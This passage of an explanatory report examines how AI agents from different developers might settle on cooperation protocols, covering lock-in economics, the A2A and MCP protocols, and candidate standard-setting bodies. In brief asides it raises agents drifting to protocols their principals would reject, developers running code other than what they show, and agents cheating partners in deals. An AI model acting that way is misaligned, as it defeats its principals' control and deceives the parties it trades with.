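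Letting agents learn protocols by copying their partners carries two risks. A company or an attacker might be able to shift a whole population to a different protocol by deploying a few agents that never change theirs. Different models' preferences could also lead each company's agents to a different convention before they meet.

However, every group contained copies of a single model, so the experiment doesn't show whether agents from different companies would agree. Matching rewarded both agents equally, whichever letter they chose, so they had nothing to bargain over. Researchers have studied this naming game since the 1990s, so the models may have recognized it from their training data. All four models are also several generations old, and the threshold varied so much among them that it could be very different for current ones.

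### Conditions that favour each route

The choice depends mainly on five conditions.

| | Agree before deployment | Let a convention emerge |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Repetition | Few encounters, or a decisive first one | Many similar encounters |
| Cost of one failure | High | Low |
| Reversibility | Agents are hard to update | Developers can update agents cheaply |
| Number of developers | Few enough to negotiate | Too many to negotiate, or not yet known |
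| Conflict of interest | Serious, but developers don't yet know which side they will be on | Slight, so any shared protocol will do |

A calculation shows how the first three interact. Suppose two agents would fail once on average while learning, and would then use the better of two protocols. If their developers instead fix a protocol now, they avoid the failure but have a 30 percent chance of choosing the worse protocol, which reduces the payoff by 0.1 per encounter. If they can't change it for 1,000 encounters, the expected loss is 0.3 × 0.1 × 1,000 = 30. Fixing the protocol now is worthwhile only if a failure would reduce the payoff by more than 30.

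A population of agents that learns a convention after deployment may converge on the worse protocol and stay there. With many developers, both routes can fail at once, because the developers may be unable to negotiate a standard and their agents may meet too rarely to learn one.

Both approaches are harder when developers' interests conflict. Developers who know which standard would favor them may hold out for it in negotiations before deployment. If conventions emerge through use, the developer who deploys the most agents first may effectively choose for everyone.

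### Provisional standards

Developers can get some of the benefits of both routes by adopting a standard with a review date. In the example above, a review after 200 encounters would reduce the expected loss due to a wrong choice from 30 to 6, if developers could then correct the mistake without further loss. Setting a protocol now would be worthwhile if a failure caused a loss of more than 6. Fearon's model also implies that developers have less reason to fight over a standard that will soon come up for review.

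The parties should settle in advance what happens if the review ends without agreement. Suppose the provisional standard in the two-protocol game is A. If A stays in force until both sides agree to replace it, player 1 can keep its payoff of 4 by refusing every change. If A expires, both may end up with nothing. A better default would be the even lottery between A and B, with average payoffs of (3, 1.5). Player 1 then can't guarantee itself A by blocking agreement, and a failed review doesn't end cooperation.

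Changing a standard also requires a transition, because an agent that switches alone will no longer match its partners. Developers could announce the new version in advance, have their agents support both versions for a while, and switch the default on a fixed date. They can drop the old version once few partners still need it.

A more modest option is to fix only the fallback and the procedure for change, and let the rest emerge through use. A good fallback reduces the losses from mismatches while agents learn. Suppose agents in the two-protocol game would average (3, 1.5) once they matched. With a fallback of (0, 0), player 1 loses 3 and player 2 loses 1.5 in each mismatch. If they have agreed on a fallback of (2, 1), those losses fall to 1 and 0.5. Agents can then make three times as many failed attempts for the same total loss, although they also lose less by holding out for a favourite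 protocol.

Developers can also fix how agents bargain without fixing what they agree on. Albayaydh and Zhao compared free-form negotiation with a structured procedure for making offers. With the procedure, each of two language models reached a deal in every trial, compared with about 97 and 93 percent of trials without it. With 30 trials per condition, that is a gain of only one or two deals per model. Checking each message against the rules before delivering it also made the results less variable.

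The procedure for changing protocols should limit how much agents can change on their own. If agents copy whatever has recently worked, a few committed agents may be able to move the rest to a protocol that their principals would reject. To prevent this, developers could let agents learn which protocol to use from an approved list, but require developer approval for any addition. Agents could also learn freely in small, reversible deals and use a protocol fixed in advance when a single failure would be serious. Developers would then have to agree on which deals require the fixed protocol, since otherwise one agent may treat a deal as routine while the other treats it as critical.

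## Network effects, standards wars and lock-in

A developer may adopt a protocol mainly because others already use it, even if a better one exists. Economists call this a network effect, where a product becomes more valuable to each user as more people use compatible products. Their work on telephones, keyboards and video formats helps predict how long an early choice of cooperation protocol might last and what it would take to change it.

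### Network effects and expectations

*Network Externalities, Competition, and Compatibility* (Katz and Shapiro, 1985) distinguishes direct from indirect network effects. The effect is direct when a telephone becomes more useful because more people have one. It is indirect when a computer becomes more useful because many people own the same kind and companies write more software for it. A cooperation protocol would probably have both effects, since each agent that uses it is a possible partner for the others, and a popular protocol would also have more testing tools and more engineers who know it well.

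In Katz and Shapiro's model, a customer will pay up to *r* + *v*(*y*) for a product, where *r* is what the product is worth to that customer without other users and *v*(*y*) is the value that a network of *y* users adds. Customers must choose before they know how large each network will be, so they act on their expectations. Suppose *v*(*y*) is the square root of *y*, and customers expect protocol P to have 100 users and an otherwise identical protocol Q to have 9. P is then worth 10 − 3 = 7 more to each of them. If they expected the reverse, Q would be worth 7 more. Either expectation can be self-fulfilling, so incompatible products can have several equilibria. Compatible products have only one, because all customers join the same network.

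Firms therefore disagree about whether to make their products compatible. Suppose 90 companies use P and 10 use Q. Linking the two networks raises the number of partners a P user can reach from 89 to 99, and the number a Q user can reach from 9 to 99. But P's owner loses the advantage that drew customers to P. Katz and Shapiro find that firms with large networks or good reputations tend to oppose compatibility even when it would benefit society, while firms with small networks tend to favour it, sometimes even when it would leave society worse off. Farrell and Klemperer (2006), who survey the later literature, conclude that firms probably choose incompatibility too often.

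### How a worse protocol survives

Suppose ten companies each have an agent that deals once per round with every other company's agent. A deal earns each side 2 under the old protocol and 3 under a new one, while agents with different protocols earn nothing together. All ten companies start with the old protocol and earn 18 each per round, but they would earn 27 each if they all switched. The table shows what a company earns per round, depending on how many others have already switched.

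| Other companies using the new protocol | Earnings from switching | Earnings from staying |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 18 |
| 1 | 3 | 16 |
| 2 | 6 | 14 |
| 3 | 9 | 12 |
| 4 | 12 | 10 |
| 9 | 27 | 0 |

A company gains by switching only after four others have switched. The first to switch loses 18 per round, while each of the other nine loses only 2. *Installed Base and Compatibility* (Farrell and Saloner, 1986) calls the resulting delay excess inertia. It arises when users must switch gradually, because the early ones bear most of the temporary losses from incompatibility. The companies could avoid it by all switching on the same day. Eight would be enough, since each would earn 21 even if the other two never followed.

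Farrell and Saloner also describe the opposite problem, excess momentum, in which newcomers adopt a new standard too readily and strand the existing users. Suppose ten companies have agents they can't update, and ten new companies enter the market. If the newcomers choose the old protocol, each of the twenty earns 38 per round. If they choose a new protocol worth 4.5 per deal, the newcomers earn 40.5 each and the existing companies earn 18 each. The newcomers gain 25 in total, while the existing companies lose 200.

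### Chance and increasing returns

The economist Brian Arthur studied how small early events can decide which technology wins. According to the Santa Fe Institute's profile *W. Brian Arthur*, Alfred Marshall had speculated in 1890 that a market with increasing returns would go to whichever firm first got a good start. Any firm could win, so theory could not predict which one would. *Path Dependence* explains that Arthur treated the market's growth as a process in which positive feedback magnifies random events.

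In a simplified model of this type, developers arrive one at a time and choose between two protocols, P and Q. Each developer values their favourite at 0.45 more than the other, and each existing user of a protocol adds 0.1 to its value. Once one protocol leads by five users, its lead is worth 0.5, so every later developer chooses it regardless of taste. If 60 percent of developers prefer P, Q still wins about 12 percent of the time because enough of its supporters happen to arrive early.

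### The dispute over QWERTY

A 1985 article by the economic historian Paul David made the QWERTY keyboard the best-known example of lock-in. Typists learned QWERTY because most offices used it, and offices bought QWERTY machines because most typists knew the layout. August Dvorak patented a rival layout in 1936. David cited US Navy experiments in which retraining typists on Dvorak's layout paid for itself within ten days of full-time work, yet hardly anyone switched.

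Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis replied in 1990 that the evidence for Dvorak's layout was poor. They suspected that Dvorak had taken part in the Navy's tests, and they pointed to a 1956 government study that found no benefit from retraining. According to Farrell and Simcoe's *Four Paths to Compatibility* (2011), Liebowitz and Margolis expect markets usually to settle on the best available technology if the gains from switching exceed the costs.

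This condition matters for the ten companies too. Each would gain 9 per round if all of them switched. If rebuilding an agent costs 100 and something newer will replace both protocols after ten rounds, the companies are right to keep the old protocol. If the new protocol would last for twenty rounds, each company forgoes a net gain of 80 by staying. The wide use of a worse protocol therefore does not by itself show that lock-in has done harm.

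The keyboard dispute is hard to settle with other cases. Farrell and Simcoe note that a good test would need early leads assigned at random to technologies that clearly differ in quality, which rarely happens. An article from IIASA, the Austrian research institute where Arthur wrote an early paper on the subject, repeats the traditional story about QWERTY and adds that the VHS videotape beat a technically better rival, Beta. But VHS tapes could record for longer, so which format was better depends on what buyers wanted. Developers of AI agents have an advantage because they can run competing protocols in simulation and measure the difference before deciding whether it justifies switching.

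### How companies fight standards wars

Shapiro and Varian, in *The Art of Standards Wars*, define a standards war as a battle for market dominance between incompatible technologies. Lecture slides from National Chiao Tung University (2006) list the two basic tactics for fighting one. The first is preemption, or building a large user base early, which can backfire if the technology is still improving quickly or the first version is poor. The second is managing expectations. People join the network they expect to win, so companies announce products early, sometimes long before the products exist.

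The slides also list seven assets that help in a standards war: existing users, patents and other intellectual property, the ability to innovate, a head start, manufacturing, strong complementary products, and reputation. An AI company with a popular model has several of these before it publishes any protocol.

Companies can also compete on price. Farrell and Saloner show that a temporary price cut can keep a competitor out permanently, because the users it attracts still make the network more valuable after the price goes back up. A company that falls behind can bundle its technology with something people already want, as Sony did when it put a Blu-ray player in its PlayStation console.

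Three contests that Farrell and Simcoe discuss ended in quite different ways:

- Makers of 56K modems, which connected computers to the internet by telephone, backed two incompatible designs. The contest seems to have delayed purchases, and it ended with a compromise standard that used elements of both.
- Blu-ray and HD-DVD each had their own industry forum. Film studios played a large part in deciding the winner, because a player is of little use without films.
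- Bluetooth's designers meant it for home networks, where Wi-Fi prevailed. Bluetooth then found a different use in headsets and keyboards, so the two did not have to compete.

The modem case suggests that developers who can't agree on a cooperation protocol might combine parts of the competing ones, as in the alternating compromise between protocols A and B. They can also learn from Blu-ray to watch companies that supply something all agents need, such as a marketplace or a payment service. The Bluetooth case suggests that agents in different industries may not need the same protocol.

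### Converters between rival standards

A converter lets users of different standards work together without either side giving up its own. According to Farrell and Simcoe, converters spread the cost of compatibility and can avoid a long deadlock, because each side only has to publish its specifications and let the other build the converter.

Suppose a converter lets the ten companies work together across the old and new protocols, with each such deal worth 1.5. The first company to switch then earns 13.5 instead of 0, so its loss falls from 18 to 4.5. Switching becomes worthwhile after three others have switched, rather than four. But the converter also reduces the pressure to leave the old protocol, since the last company still using it would earn 13.5 instead of 0.

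A company with a large network may try to block converters. Atari built one so that its customers could play games written for Nintendo's console, but Nintendo blocked it by asserting intellectual property rights in a chip inside each game. Converters can also work badly. The driver software that connects operating systems to printers and other devices is widely believed to be the most common cause of system failures.

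A converter between two cooperation protocols can translate the format of an offer, but it can't reconcile different rules for dividing the gains. If one agent insists on protocol A and the other on protocol B, the converter would have to determine which agent gives way.

### The protocols that connect AI agents

AI companies are now competing over protocols that let agents communicate. Anthropic released the Model Context Protocol (MCP) in November 2024 to connect agents to tools and data. Google's Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) connects agents to other agents. Google announced it on April 9, 2025, with more than 50 partners, and handed it to the Linux Foundation that June, according to *Agent2Agent Protocol (A2A)* (Rijo, 2026).

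*The protocol proliferation problem* (Branscombe, 2026) lists several other protocols. Authors from Microsoft, Google and Hugging Face released the newest, Agentic Resource Discovery, in the summer of 2026. Cisco started AGNTCY, which covers discovery and identity. The list also includes the Agent Network Protocol and AGTP, a proposal to move agent traffic off HTTP, the system that carries web pages. Three different protocols share the abbreviation ACP. One of them, IBM's Agent Communication Protocol, merged into A2A in 2025. David Mooter, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, told Branscombe that "there's a land grab" among organizations.

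Many of these protocols are not direct rivals because, as Green (2026) notes in *AI Agent Standards*, most of the well-known ones solve different problems at different layers. Rijo reports that test agents from the advertising industry's technical body use MCP as their main route and A2A for conversational queries. The sharpest competition may be over discovery. Branscombe points out that whoever controls how agents find services can influence which services they find.

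In August 2026, A2A joined MCP at the Agentic AI Foundation, which operates under the Linux Foundation. A2A Protocol's *A New Chapter for A2A* (2026), the project's own account, reports that 150-odd organizations back the protocol, that companies in supply chains and financial services use it in production, and that Google, Amazon and Microsoft have built support for it into their cloud services. But backers may not use the protocol much. Rijo counts only 5 users among 22 AI firms, though that sample is too small to show how common A2A is overall.

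### What these protocols standardize

Zhou, Chai and colleagues (2026), in *Externalization in LLM Agents*, describe agent protocols as machine-readable contracts for finding, calling and delegating to other agents and tools, and for managing permissions. An exchange under A2A, as Rijo describes it, works roughly like this:

1. The client, which is the agent that wants something done, fetches the other agent's Agent Card. This file lists the agent's skills, its addresses and the ways to log in.
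2. The client logs in and sends a message, which can contain text, files or structured data.
3. The other agent either answers at once or opens a task with its own identifier.
4. The task moves through defined states. It can pause while the agent waits for more information or for credentials.
5. The task ends as completed, failed, cancelled or rejected, and then accepts no further messages.

The next table compares what A2A specifies with what each developer must still decide.

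| Stage | What A2A specifies | What it leaves open |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Discovery | The format of the Agent Card and its usual web address | Which agents to trust, and how to search for them in a registry |
| Messages | The sender's role and the types of content | What to offer, and whether to tell the truth |
| Accepting a task | Ways to start, pause or reject it | When to cooperate, and on what terms |
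| Dividing the gains | Nothing | Prices, shares and fallbacks |
| After a breach | Labels for failed and cancelled tasks | What counts as a breach, and whether to punish, forgive or renegotiate |

Two agents can therefore follow A2A fully and still fail to cooperate. In the two-protocol game, they could read each other's Agent Cards and exchange valid messages, but one could insist on protocol A and the other on protocol B until one rejects the task.

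A2A also differs from the program game in that the client can't see the other agent's reasoning, memory or tools, so FairBot would have no code to read. Developers could send code as a file or add a field for it, but they would have to agree on how.

Albayaydh and Zhao propose a message format for bargaining, designed as an extension to A2A. Its three message types are an offer, an acceptance, and a rejection that ends the talks. The format fixes the deadline when a task begins, and an agent must state a reason if it makes its own offer worse twice in a row. Agents choose their own offers. Because A2A has a formal process for adopting extensions, developers could standardize parts of a cooperation protocol this way without replacing A2A.

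### Breaking changes in 2026

Both protocols changed in 2026 in ways that broke older software. According to the Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A v1.0*, the March release of A2A 1.0 renamed the main commands, changed how messages mark their contents, and changed the label for a task in progress from "working" to "TASK_STATE_WORKING". An agent that looks for the old label won't recognize the new one, even though both mean the same thing, just as CliqueBot doesn't recognize a program that behaves as it does but is written differently.

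The project's software kits include a compatibility mode for version 0.3 that converts between the old and new formats. But the project maintains kits for six programming languages and doesn't release them all at the same time. The JavaScript kit didn't reach its full 1.0 release until July 22, four months after the specification was final.

The MCP specification of July 28, 2026 removed the opening exchange in which client and server agreed on a version and supported features. Agentic AI Foundation's *MCP 2026 Spec Changes* explains that every request now carries this information. Servers no longer have to store information from earlier requests, which makes it easier to spread the work over many machines. The new version also moves some features from the core into optional extensions with their own version numbers. Developers of cooperation protocols could use the same arrangement, with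 a small core that all agents share and separate extensions for particular ways of bargaining.

These changes suggest that A2A and MCP are not yet locked in. They also show that central maintenance helps, since each project could publish one new version for everyone to move to.

### Whether agents' habits become the standard

Albayaydh and Zhao warn that agents' habits will become standard practice by default, and their experiments suggest what those habits might be. In one task, two agents divided 100 units each of two goods. One agent valued the first good at 2 per unit and the second at 1, and the other agent had the opposite preferences. They earned 400 in total if each took the good it valued more, but only 300 if they split both goods evenly.

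Without a set procedure, two small Llama models reached deals worth an average of 75 and 76 percent of the maximum, nearly the same as even splits would give. With the bargaining format and automatic checks, the averages rose to 78 and 83 percent. If deals like the first ones became normal, agents would miss about a quarter of the possible gains. The evidence is thin because it comes from 30 trials per condition with two models far weaker than current ones.

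Common behaviour becomes hard to change only if an agent does worse by departing from it alone. Splitting everything evenly doesn't meet this condition, because an agent that proposes a better trade loses little if its partner refuses and they fall back on the even split. But once most agents reject any offer below half, an agent that offers less will keep losing deals, even where a smaller share would be reasonable. The argument for lock-in is therefore strongest for habits that determine which offers and signals partners will accept.

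Agents also need to behave alike before a convention can form, and so far they don't. In Affonso's tests, cooperation rates varied widely between models and changed sharply between versions from the same company, so partners can hardly rely on behaviour that the next upgrade may reverse.

Some defaults may still last, particularly those that other software depends on. If developers build marketplaces, insurance and security reviews around agents that hide their workings, it may be hard to introduce protocols that require agents to show their code. If a harmful habit takes hold, no organization can change it by issuing a new release, the way A2A's maintainers could rename a task state.

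### Where the analogy with products fails

Most classic examples of lock-in involve machines or skills that are hard to replace. A typist has to spend weeks learning a new keyboard, and a household can't turn an HD DVD player into a Blu-ray player. By contrast, a developer can update thousands of AI agents by distributing a new file, and one agent can support several protocols at once.

Supporting both the old and the new protocol greatly weakens excess inertia. Suppose each of the ten companies can do this for an extra 1.5 per round, and agents use the new protocol whenever both sides support it. The first company to support both loses 1.5 per round, instead of the 18 it would lose by switching outright. A company gains from supporting both once two others do, and if all ten do, each earns 25.5. They can then drop the old protocol together and each earn the full 27.

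But developers have to test each update with other companies' agents, and the delays in A2A's software kits show that even a change of format can take months to spread. Some agents may also run on devices or in regulated systems that their owners can't easily update. Those owners could end up stranded, like the ten existing companies in the example of excess momentum.

Cheap updates don't remove conflicts of interest either. The ten companies all prefer the new protocol, so they only need to coordinate the move. But in the two-protocol game, if every agent already uses A, player 1's developer would refuse to add B even if adding it cost nothing.

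## Who could set the standard

A2A and MCP have maintainers who can publish a new version for everyone, but nobody has that role for cooperation protocols. Someone would have to settle at least the parts that must be the same for all agents, such as the renegotiation template, the fallback, and the list of protocols from which agents choose using a public random number.

An authority would need influence over the main developers, because a standard helps only when both agents in an encounter follow it. If 80 percent of agents follow it and agents meet at random, both follow it in only 64 percent of encounters. The authority would need to be neutral, because the choice of protocol also determines who gains. It would need people who understand both the theory and the agents that companies deploy, and it would have to decide before agents' habits become hard to change. It would also need a way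 to enforce the standard, because a developer can benefit by showing one program and running another.

The table gives a rough rating of each candidate.

| Candidate | Reach | Neutrality | Technical competence | Speed | Enforcement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dominant developer | Its own agents and their partners | Low | High | High | Can refuse to deal with other agents |
| Agreement among leading laboratories | Most widely used models | Low | High | Medium | Weak |
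| Agentic AI Foundation | Broad, but led by US companies | Medium | High | Medium to high | Weak |
| IETF and W3C | Worldwide | High | High | Low | None |
| ISO/IEC and European committees | Worldwide or European | High | Medium | Low | Through laws and contracts that cite them |
| NIST | Mainly the United States | Medium | High | Medium | Indirect |
| Governments | Their own territory, or a treaty's members | Varies | Low to medium | Low | Strong |
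| Marketplaces | Agents that trade there | Low | Medium | High | Strong, by exclusion |

Most of these candidates already work on AI agents, but almost entirely on messaging, identity and security. Their published plans barely cover cooperative conduct, meaning when agents should cooperate, how they should divide the gains and what should follow a breach.

### A dominant developer or a group of laboratories

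Farrell and Simcoe's *Four Paths to Compatibility* lists following a leader as one of four ways to make products compatible. Agent protocols have mostly started this way. Anthropic wrote MCP and Google wrote A2A, and each later handed its protocol to a neutral body. Goodtech's *Agentic AI Foundation* reports four more handovers in October 2026. Anthropic handed over a format for packaging agents' skills, OpenAI a format for requests to language models, Hugging Face a training environment, and Alibaba a secure place to run agents' code.

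A leader could launch a cooperation protocol in the same way, and faster than any committee could. But the first version would probably suit the leader's own users. If most of them were in player 1's position, the leader would have reason to publish protocol A, and the neutral body would then inherit A as the status quo.

Laboratories can also agree among themselves when they want the same thing. *AAIF's First Quarter Success Story* (Nalley, 2026) describes how OpenAI and Anthropic combined OpenAI's software kit with a community project to create MCP Apps, which lets tools show forms and charts inside a conversation. MCP Apps came out on January 26, 2026, less than seven weeks after the Agentic AI Foundation's launch. Nalley credits the foundation's neutral governance, but also chairs its board. Both companies gained from a common format, so this was close to a pure coordination problem and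 is weak evidence that they could agree on how to divide gains.

### How the Agentic AI Foundation works

The Linux Foundation launched the Agentic AI Foundation (AAIF) on December 9, 2025, with MCP and two other projects. NinjaTech AI, a member company, lists the AAIF's eight founding Platinum members as Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Block, Bloomberg, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. The table shows the membership tiers on the AAIF's website, with the fees for organizations that already belong to the Linux Foundation.

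| Tier | Fee | Role in governance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Platinum | $350,000, with all eight places taken | A guaranteed seat on the Governing Board |
| Gold | $200,000 | Can nominate candidates for a shared board seat, which Gold members fill by election |
| Silver | $5,000 to $75,000, depending on number of employees | Can join working groups and nominate people for committees |
| Associate | Free for approved nonprofits, universities and government bodies | Can join in and propose working groups, but has no vote and no board seat |

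The Agentic AI Foundation's *Members*, an earlier version of the same page, also listed "full voting rights on key governance and policy decisions" among the Platinum benefits. The board sets the foundation's strategic direction. It appointed a Technical Committee, with one representative from each Platinum member, to set requirements for new projects and review proposals. The same eight companies therefore dominate both bodies, although they are less than 3 percent of members. In January 2026, Zhong Wu of Shopify joined the board to represent Gold members.

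Membership in the Agentic AI Foundation grew from 146 organizations in February 2026 to 190 in May, according to the Linux Foundation's *Agentic AI Foundation Adds 43 New Members* (2026). The Agentic AI Foundation (2026) announced in October that it had 305 members.

Critics and staff have both found fault with the access that members get. On a W3C mailing list, Melvin Carvalho described the foundation as "a pay for access model". Cornejo (2025), in *Agentic AI Foundation*, replied with links to the fees that W3C and the Eclipse Foundation charge. Pineda (2026), in *A Stronger Voice*, concedes on the foundation's site that how to contribute "stayed foggy" for members who wanted to.

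The foundation does have some safeguards that keep a company with a board seat from simply rewriting A2A. Anyone can watch the Technical Committee's meetings, held every two weeks, and each project is to have its own rules for making changes.

Agentic AI Foundation's *Projects* lists ten formats, tools, gateways and messaging protocols, but no cooperation protocol. Nalley reports that the board has also set up seven working groups, which cover commerce, identity, reliability, workflows, security, monitoring and regulation. The commerce group is the natural place to discuss how agents bargain, and the identity group is due to address how agents establish trust for transactions. The foundation hosts A2A, so it could publish a renegotiation template as an A2A extension without creating a new organization. The foundation would be a less convincing judge of how to divide gains, because the companies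 with guaranteed seats have a commercial stake in the answer.

### The IETF and the W3C

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) writes many of the standards the internet runs on. *Governance, Process, and Getting Things Done* calls it the extreme case of open membership, because it has no formal members and decides by rough consensus among individuals.

In July 2026 the IETF met in Vienna to consider forming a working group on agent communication, called agentproto. The draft charter, in the IETF's *Agent Communication Protocols (agentproto)* (2026), covers how agents start, maintain and end a session. It excludes "standardization of agent behavior, decision-making, or planning semantics", so the group couldn't take up a cooperation protocol under that draft.

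The participants supported the group but not its plan. The draft IETF's *Minutes — Agent Communication Protocols (agentproto) BoF* (2026) record non-binding shows of hands:

| Question | Yes | No |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Is the need for interoperability clear? | 155 | 30 |
| Is the IETF the right place? | 158 | 30 |
| Is the initial scope correct? | 38 | 124 |
| Should a group form with this charter? | 154 | 51 |
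| Would you write or review drafts? | 137 | 17 |
| Would you implement the protocols? | 42 | 28 |

In the last two rows, far more people offered to write a standard than to build it, which suggests a practical problem. One participant asked why the MCP and A2A communities, which already manage sessions at scale, would rebuild their systems on an IETF protocol. Another, Naveed Ihsanullah, observed that sessions end and credentials expire, but an audit is useful only if someone can identify who was responsible for an agent's actions. A cooperation standard also needs a way to identify who is responsible, because a developer can escape a bad reputation or a penalty that isn't tied to a lasting owner.

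At the same meeting, the IETF put off a decision on a group for agent discovery, despite twelve drafts (Hayes, 2026, *IETF Defers DAWN Charter Despite 12 Drafts and Broad Industry Support*). In November the IETF scheduled a session on whether to form a group on auditing, with use cases that included individual users and companies' cloud services. Audit records could show whether an agent kept its side of a deal, so this work may be the closest the IETF has come to supporting cooperative behavior.

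The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which writes standards for the web, has an AI Agent Protocol Community Group. W3C's mailing list archive *public-agentprotocol@w3.org from November 2025 by thread* (2025) shows that the group was meeting regularly and that one participant was looking for supporters for a second group on the meaning of agents' messages. W3C community groups can publish reports, but they can't issue formal web standards.

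### ISO/IEC, NIST and governments

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) run a joint committee on AI, in which national standards bodies vote. Their votes give its decisions legitimacy with governments, but the several rounds of voting take years. Its best-known AI standard, ISO/IEC 42001, covers how an organization should manage its AI systems, but not how one company's agent should treat another's.

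The European committees CEN and CENELEC are writing standards to support the EU's AI Act. Once the EU has formally listed a standard, companies that follow it are legally presumed to comply with the part of the Act it covers. This strong incentive would be a useful model for cooperation protocols. But the Act mostly places duties on the provider of a single system, such as managing risks and allowing human oversight, so two systems could both comply even if one used protocol A and the other used protocol B.

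The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has an AI Agent Standards Initiative. NIST's *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation* lists its aims as confident adoption, security and interoperability. According to ANSI's *NIST Launches AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026), NIST plans to support industry-developed standards, community-maintained open-source protocols, and research on agents' security and identity. Those plans don't mention bargaining or the division of gains.

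NIST can't require companies to follow its standards, but it has indirect influence. The law firm Pillsbury (2026) advises financial institutions to take part early, because the standards may later shape procurement requirements and supervisory actions. NIST also joined the AAIF in 2026 as an Associate, the tier without a vote.

A government could go further and write a cooperation rule into law. A law's main advantage is enforcement. If cheating is hard to detect, deterring it can take a penalty several times the value of the deal, which a regulator can impose but a voluntary committee can't. But a law takes a long time to change, so it could easily become outdated.

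A treaty would extend the same rule to several countries, but the more powerful ones might then decide which arrangement they all adopt, as Krasner argued about global communications. Countries whose companies lead the market may also prefer to wait.

### Marketplaces that set rules for agents

A marketplace can require every agent that trades there to use a certain protocol, and it can check their conduct because deals pass through its systems. It doesn't need other marketplaces to agree. Anthropic set the rules in its Project Deal experiment without consulting any standards body.

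A marketplace can deter cheating by excluding the agents it catches. Suppose an agent gains 1 by cheating in a deal, the marketplace catches it 10 percent of the time, and each later deal there is worth 2 more to the agent than its fallback. If the agent expects more than five further deals, cheating loses it more on average than it gains. A marketplace can also run both sides' programs itself, so neither developer has to trust the other's computer.

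But marketplaces have interests too. One that charges a percentage of each deal would prefer protocol A to B. Competing marketplaces could also adopt incompatible rules, and agents would then need a separate protocol for each. Marketplaces are therefore better suited to enforcing a standard than to choosing one for everybody.

### Why committees are slow

Most standards committees work by consensus. Someone submits a draft, others raise objections, and the group publishes a version once the chairs judge that the remaining objections don't justify further delay. This process works well for finding technical errors, which everyone wants to fix, but less well when two companies each want their own design, since either can keep objecting.

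*Choosing the Rules for Consensus Standardization* (Farrell and Simcoe, 2009) models consensus standard-setting as a war of attrition, in which each sponsor of a design waits for the other to give up. In the model, sponsors can't pay each other or merge their designs, and each knows the quality of its own design but not the other's. A sponsor with a better design gains more by winning, so it holds out longer. Waiting therefore helps select the better design but delays its benefits.

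A simple version shows the trade-off. Two companies each sponsor a design whose quality is equally likely to be any value between 0 and 1. The total value of the standard equals the quality of the winning design. The winner's sponsor gets a share *w* of that value, and the other sponsor gets the rest, *l*. Both discount the future at a rate of *r* per year.

1. By waiting a little longer, a sponsor may win if the rival gives up, but otherwise it only delays the benefits of the rival's design.
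2. In equilibrium, these two effects balance when a sponsor with a design of quality *q* waits for −*k* ln(1 − *q*²)/*r* years, where *k* = (*w* − *l*)/*l*.
3. The sponsor of the worse design therefore gives up first, and the better design always wins.

Suppose the winner gets 75 percent, the discount rate is 10 percent, and the designs have qualities of 0.5 and 0.8. The first sponsor gives up after about 5.8 years. By then, discounting has reduced the better design's value from 0.8 to 0.45. Tossing a coin at the start would have given 0.65 on average.

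Farrell and Simcoe find that an immediate random choice can be better or worse than waiting, and that a neutral party who breaks deadlocks can improve on both, even without knowing which design is better. In the simple version, the neutral party could be a chair who gives each sponsor a chance to withdraw, then tosses a coin if both or neither does. A sponsor withdraws if it would gain more from an average rival design than from its own. If the winner gets 75 percent of the gains, a sponsor withdraws when its design's quality is below one sixth on a scale from 0 to 1.

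The table shows the average value of each method, after discounting for delay. Choosing the better design at once would give 0.667.

| Winner's share | Waiting | Average delay at a 10% discount rate | Coin toss | Chance to withdraw, then coin toss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 60% | 0.589 | 1.1 years | 0.5 | 0.611 |
| 67% | 0.533 | 2.3 years | 0.5 | 0.594 |
| 75% | 0.457 | 4.5 years | 0.5 | 0.569 |
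| 80% | 0.406 | 6.8 years | 0.5 | 0.555 |

Waiting beats the coin toss only when the sponsors' interests are fairly close. Narrowing the gap between what the winner and loser get shortens the delay, and Farrell and Simcoe show that it can also give sponsors more reason to improve their designs, even though winning is worth less. In the example, a sponsor whose design is already near the top gains about 0.47 per unit of extra quality when the winner gets 60 percent, but only 0.37 when the winner gets 80 percent, because the longer wait uses up more of the value.

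Commercial conflict appears to slow standards committees. Between 1993 and 2003, the IETF took longer and longer to produce standards. Simcoe (2012), in *Standard Setting Committees*, links the slowdown to conflicts over who would gain, which arose as the internet rapidly became commercial. Other things changed at the IETF in those years, so the study can't show that a committee on AI agents would slow down by the same amount. Still, such a committee would start with the commercial conflicts that the early IETF mostly lacked.

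In *Choosing the Rules for Formal Standardization*, Farrell (1996) considers several ways to reduce delay, including different voting rules, different patent policies and an earlier start. Starting early should especially help with cooperation protocols, because developers don't yet know which side of a deal their users will be on. Committees can also look for compromises that the model excludes, such as the even lottery between protocols A and B.

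### Patents and licence terms

Patents widen the gap between winner and loser, because the owner of a patented design can charge everyone else for using it. The owner can also charge more after the vote, once developers have built the design and would have to pay to switch. Suppose a patented design is worth 10 to each developer and a free alternative is worth 9. Before anyone has built either, the owner can charge each developer at most 1. Once everyone has built the patented design and switching would cost 4, the owner can charge up to 5.

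Standards bodies try to prevent this with disclosure rules and licensing commitments. IETF participants, for example, who know that a contribution is covered by a patent belonging to them, their employer or their sponsor must either disclose this or stay out of the discussion. Under a licensing commitment, patent owners promise to license on reasonable terms or for free. *The Rules of Standard Setting Organizations* (Chiao, Lerner and Tirole, 2005) found that bodies that require free licensing are less likely to require disclosure. This makes sense, since members have less need to know who owns a patent if nobody can charge for it.

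For a cooperation protocol, free licensing is probably the better choice. "Reasonable" terms could lead to disputes over price, and even a small fee per deal could make a protocol unattractive for agents that make many small deals. The A2A Protocol project publishes its documentation under the Apache License 2.0, which lets anyone use the work for free and includes a patent licence from each contributor. But the licence doesn't cover patents held by companies that never contributed. The AAIF offers its Platinum and Gold members access to a program meant to deter companies that own patents only to sue over them. The program isn't among the listed benefits for Silver and Associate members, who can least afford a lawsuit.

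### When cooperation becomes collusion

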